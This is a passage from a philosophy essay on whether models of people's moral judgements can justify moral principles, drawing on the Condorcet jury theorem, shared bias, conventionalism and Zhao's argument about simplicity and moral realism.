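Applying the principle takes more than logic, as an invented case shows. A woman drives home by a side street because it is faster than the main road. If everyone with that reason did the same, the side street would fill up and stop being faster. Her plan fails in the same way as the thief's, yet hardly anyone would say she does wrong. Everyone could act on her reason if she described it as taking whichever road is less crowded, but everyone could also act on the thief's if he said that he steals only while theft is rare enough for shops not to bother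 with security.

Kim and colleagues can reply that the theft also interferes with the shopkeeper's plans, so the autonomy principle may rule it out however it is described. That reply doesn't help with the driver, because an act has to pass every test. We accept her second description largely because we already judge that she did nothing wrong. If so, judgements about cases help to decide how to state the principles, and a model of those judgements may be relevant to the principles as well as the facts.

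### Judgements as fallible readings

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts, which people can be right or wrong about. A realist can treat a moral judgement like a thermometer reading, which may be inaccurate but is still evidence of the temperature. This assumes that judgements have some connection with the moral facts, so it does not derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. If the assumption is true, a model that summarises millions of judgements might be better evidence than any one person's conscience.

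The Marquis de Condorcet provided the mathematics in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each judge has the same probability p of choosing it, independently of the others. With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 0.55, this is about 0.57, slightly better than one judge. The advantage grows with the number of judges. With 101, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 about 99.9%. But if each judge is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never.

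Condorcet's theorem shows only that large crowds magnify whatever tendency their members have. A realist who uses it to argue that crowds are good at ethics therefore needs a separate reason to believe that their members tend towards the truth. The reversal of majority opinion about homosexuality gives some reason for doubt. If the moral facts have stayed the same, the majority was wrong either before or after the reversal. That would be nearly impossible if millions of people had judged independently and each had been even slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

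### What shared bias does

Judges can make the same mistakes without copying one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never meet may still share evidence, a language, or ways of thinking, and that these common causes make their errors correlated.

Suppose everyone in a society has a similar upbringing. On three out of four moral questions, it inclines them towards the right answer, and each person is right 60% of the time. On the rest, it inclines them towards the wrong answer, and each person is right 40% of the time. Overall, each person is right 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55% of the time, as before.

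| | One judge | Majority of 101 | Majority of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 55% | 84% | almost 100% |
| Shared upbringing | 55% | 74% | 75% |

More data hardly help after the first hundred judges. Nobody can tell from the answers which quarter of the questions the majority gets wrong, because people divide about 60 to 40 on every question, whether the majority is right or wrong. This example follows a theorem in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013), which allows for circumstances that mislead everyone. Under the theorem's assumptions, larger groups are still more reliable, but only up to a limit set by how often the circumstances are misleading.

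Shared evidence causes the same problem, even without prejudice. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that Condorcet's assumption of independence often fails because jurors learn what happened only through the same testimony and exhibits. Many of the judgements that language models learn from have this weakness. If a one-line description of an act omits that the other person had agreed to it, every reader will lack that fact, however many readers there are.

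A desire to look good may also push people towards the same verdict. Hill and Garner (2021), in *Virtue signalling and the Condorcet Jury theorem*, consider the idea that a majority verdict among virtue signallers is significant evidence of the truth. If these people are all trying to please the same audience, they provide far fewer independent verdicts than there are people.

A realist can reply that scientists find out what disturbs each instrument rather than simply averaging all the readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists false beliefs about non-moral facts, personal interest, ideology and abnormal fear among the explanations of moral disagreement. A large dataset with information about the judges could help detect some of these. If slave owners defended slavery much more often than their neighbours of the same religion and education, that would be a reason to trust the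 owners less. Agreement among people with very different upbringings should count for more than agreement among people with similar ones.

This is a good reply, and it gives models a more useful role than counting votes. But the data alone do not show which influences are distortions. For example, parents think they owe more to their own children than to strangers' children. A utilitarian may call this a bias, while someone else may think the parents are recognising a real obligation.

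### If custom makes acts right

Conventionalists hold that an act is right in a community if it accords with the community's norms. They avoid the problem of misleading judgements by denying that there are moral facts beyond those norms for the judgements to misrepresent. An accurate model of the norms would then show what is right in that community. A good grammar shows what is correct French in much the same way, since it would make little sense to say that nearly all French speakers are wrong about French.

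The view also explains how two societies can disagree without either having missed a fact. Velleman, in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, compares being wrong for the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, to being tall for an Mbuti. A person who is tall for an Mbuti really is tall in one way, and the relativist must say that an act that is wrong for the Mbuti really is wrong in one way. Otherwise, Velleman argues, the relativist is a nihilist, who has denied universal morality and put nothing in its place.

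The best-known objection is that if acts are right only when they follow society's code, reformers who oppose that code are immoral by definition. Moreland (1997), in *J.P. Moreland on Relativism*, gives Gandhi and Martin Luther King as examples. Lee, in *Pojman's Arguments Against Conventionalism*, lists a similar premise, that moral reformers are always wrong if relativism is right. A model that perfectly predicted the verdicts of white voters in Alabama in 1955 would have classified segregation as right, and a conventionalist who took those voters as the community would have to accept that classification.

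A conventionalist can answer that a moral code includes principles as well as current verdicts. King appealed to the statement in the Declaration of Independence that all men are created equal, which most white Americans claimed to believe. By that standard, segregation was wrong. It therefore matters whether a model recovers the rules behind the verdicts, because one that only reproduced verdicts would label segregation acceptable, while one that recovered the professed principle might label it wrong.

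But a segregationist could say that the community's real principle had always been narrower and fitted its practice better. As with Kant and the authority of husbands, the version with the exception would predict better. The conventionalist needs a reason to put professed principles above practice, and a model of both cannot provide one. Even with such a reason, a reformer in a society that had never professed equality would be wrong by its norms. Conventionalists can condemn that society by their own society's norms, but they cannot say that its first abolitionist had discovered a mistake.

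It is also unclear how conventionalism can account for disputes between communities. Suppose one society requires women to veil their faces in public and another does not. If each side is only reporting its own norms, both are correct and, as Moore objected in 1912, they are not contradicting each other. Velleman answers that they can still have a practical disagreement about how to treat people. Boghossian, in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention*, doubts that any form of relativism can allow for genuine disagreement while holding that both views are equally valid.

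Appealing to tolerance does not help, because the norms of one's own society may favour intolerance, as Rachels notes in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*. A company that wanted one model to advise people in both societies would have to decide whose norms to use, and neither set has authority over the other.

### Using a model to question our own judgements

A more modest proposal is to derive principles from the model and leave people to accept or reject them. Kim and colleagues mention that programmers can derive readable rules that approximate a learned model and perhaps subject these to ethical evaluation. This avoids the fallacy, because the model only describes someone's verdicts, and whoever evaluates the rules makes the normative judgement. Nor does anyone first have to decide whether there are moral facts.

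In an invented example, a doctor looks at 60 pairs of patients and chooses which patient in each pair should get a kidney. She has said that drinking should count against a patient only if it caused the disease. A model fitted to her choices shows that she also marks down patients who started drinking after they fell ill, a pattern she could have missed by looking at one pair at a time. She might decide that she has been punishing people for a habit she dislikes, and change those verdicts. Or she might realise that she was thinking of how long the new kidney would last, and change her principle. Visitors to the Moral Machine who gave status one weight in their choices and another on the sliders could have learned something similar about themselves.

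A person may accept a principle just because the model produced it. The students in Holyoak and Simon's experiment did not notice their opinions shifting, and the doctor might likewise come to believe she had always held the rule on the screen. One remedy is to show her two rules that fit her choices about equally well, along with new cases where the rules give different answers, without telling her which fits slightly better. Asking her again some weeks later would show whether her answer lasts. These precautions limit the model's influence, but they don't protect her from a prejudice she sincerely endorses. She needs arguments from other people for that, as she would without the model.

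### Who may smooth away an exception?

Anyone who builds a model of moral judgements has to decide how simple to make it. Hanson and Beckstead recommended simple principles because they expected our intuitions to contain many errors. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, the philosopher Michael Zhao argues that this reasoning makes sense only if there are moral truths for the intuitions to be wrong about.

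Zhao first explains why a realist may prefer a simple theory. Suppose we have judgements about ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises. If each kind has its own independent moral status, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong. If a single feature, such as causing suffering, determines the status of all ten, and there are 20 candidate features, there are at most 20 patterns. Assume that the patterns under each theory are equally likely and that one of the features fits all our judgements. The judgements then have a probability of 1/20 under the simple theory and 1/1,024 under the other. They are about 51 times as probable under the simple theory, which is evidence for it.

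Now suppose the best feature fits only nine of the ten judgements. If each judgement has a 10% chance of being mistaken, the probability of our judgements under the simple theory is about

0.9⁹ × 0.1 / 20 = 0.0019,

still twice 1/1,024. We should then suspect the tenth judgement, unless we thought the complicated theory at least twice as plausible to begin with. If each judgement has only a 1% chance of being mistaken, the same calculation gives 0.00046, and the complicated theory does better by about 2 to 1. Realists who trust their intuitions, as W. D. Ross did, can therefore reasonably keep a list of separate duties. Ross could also object that the 1,024 patterns are not equally likely, since a world where injuring people is fine was never a serious possibility.

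For someone who denies that there are moral truths, the probability that a moral judgement is mistaken has no clear meaning. Quasi-realists hold that moral claims express attitudes but that we may still speak of moral truth. Zhao doubts that they can use the calculation. Disapproving of murder more strongly than of theft means thinking murder is worse, not being more certain that it is wrong, and Zhao sees no good reason why attitudes should obey the rules of probability.

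Zhao also responds to three other reasons for wanting a simple theory. It might be easier to use, but people make most everyday judgements without effort, while applying utilitarianism can take enormous calculations. It might be fairer, because it avoids distinctions that nothing deeper explains. Shelly Kagan gives the example of a slaveholder whose intuitions about when to help someone being whipped depend on skin colour. Yet most people, on reflection, accept an unexplained distinction between drowning someone and letting them drown. Finally, a philosopher may just like simple theories. Zhao replies that it would be wrongly self-assertive to condemn other people's conduct because of a taste they do not share.

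Some smoothing is compatible with the argument, because Zhao counts anyone who believes in moral truths as a realist, even if those truths depend on people's attitudes. A conventionalist can therefore discard a verdict as a misreading of the community's norms. Someone who only wants to predict judgements can simplify a model as much as the test cases justify, without taking any view about moral truth.

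Suppose a simple rule disagrees with 50 of 1,000 verdicts, and people repeat those 50 after reflection. Those exceptions are then part of how they judge, and a model that leaves them out describes these people less accurately. A developer who still prefers the simple rule because they think it is more likely to be right is claiming that these people are mistaken. That claim requires a moral truth beyond their considered judgements and some reason to expect that truth to be simple.

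Zhao still allows anti-realists to drop a judgement when inconsistencies become unwieldy, or when people see which distinction it depends on and no longer endorse it, as with the doctor who disowned her dislike of drinkers. Her revision changed a few verdicts about kidneys, and Zhao thinks that without realism moral philosophy can justify little more than such limited changes.
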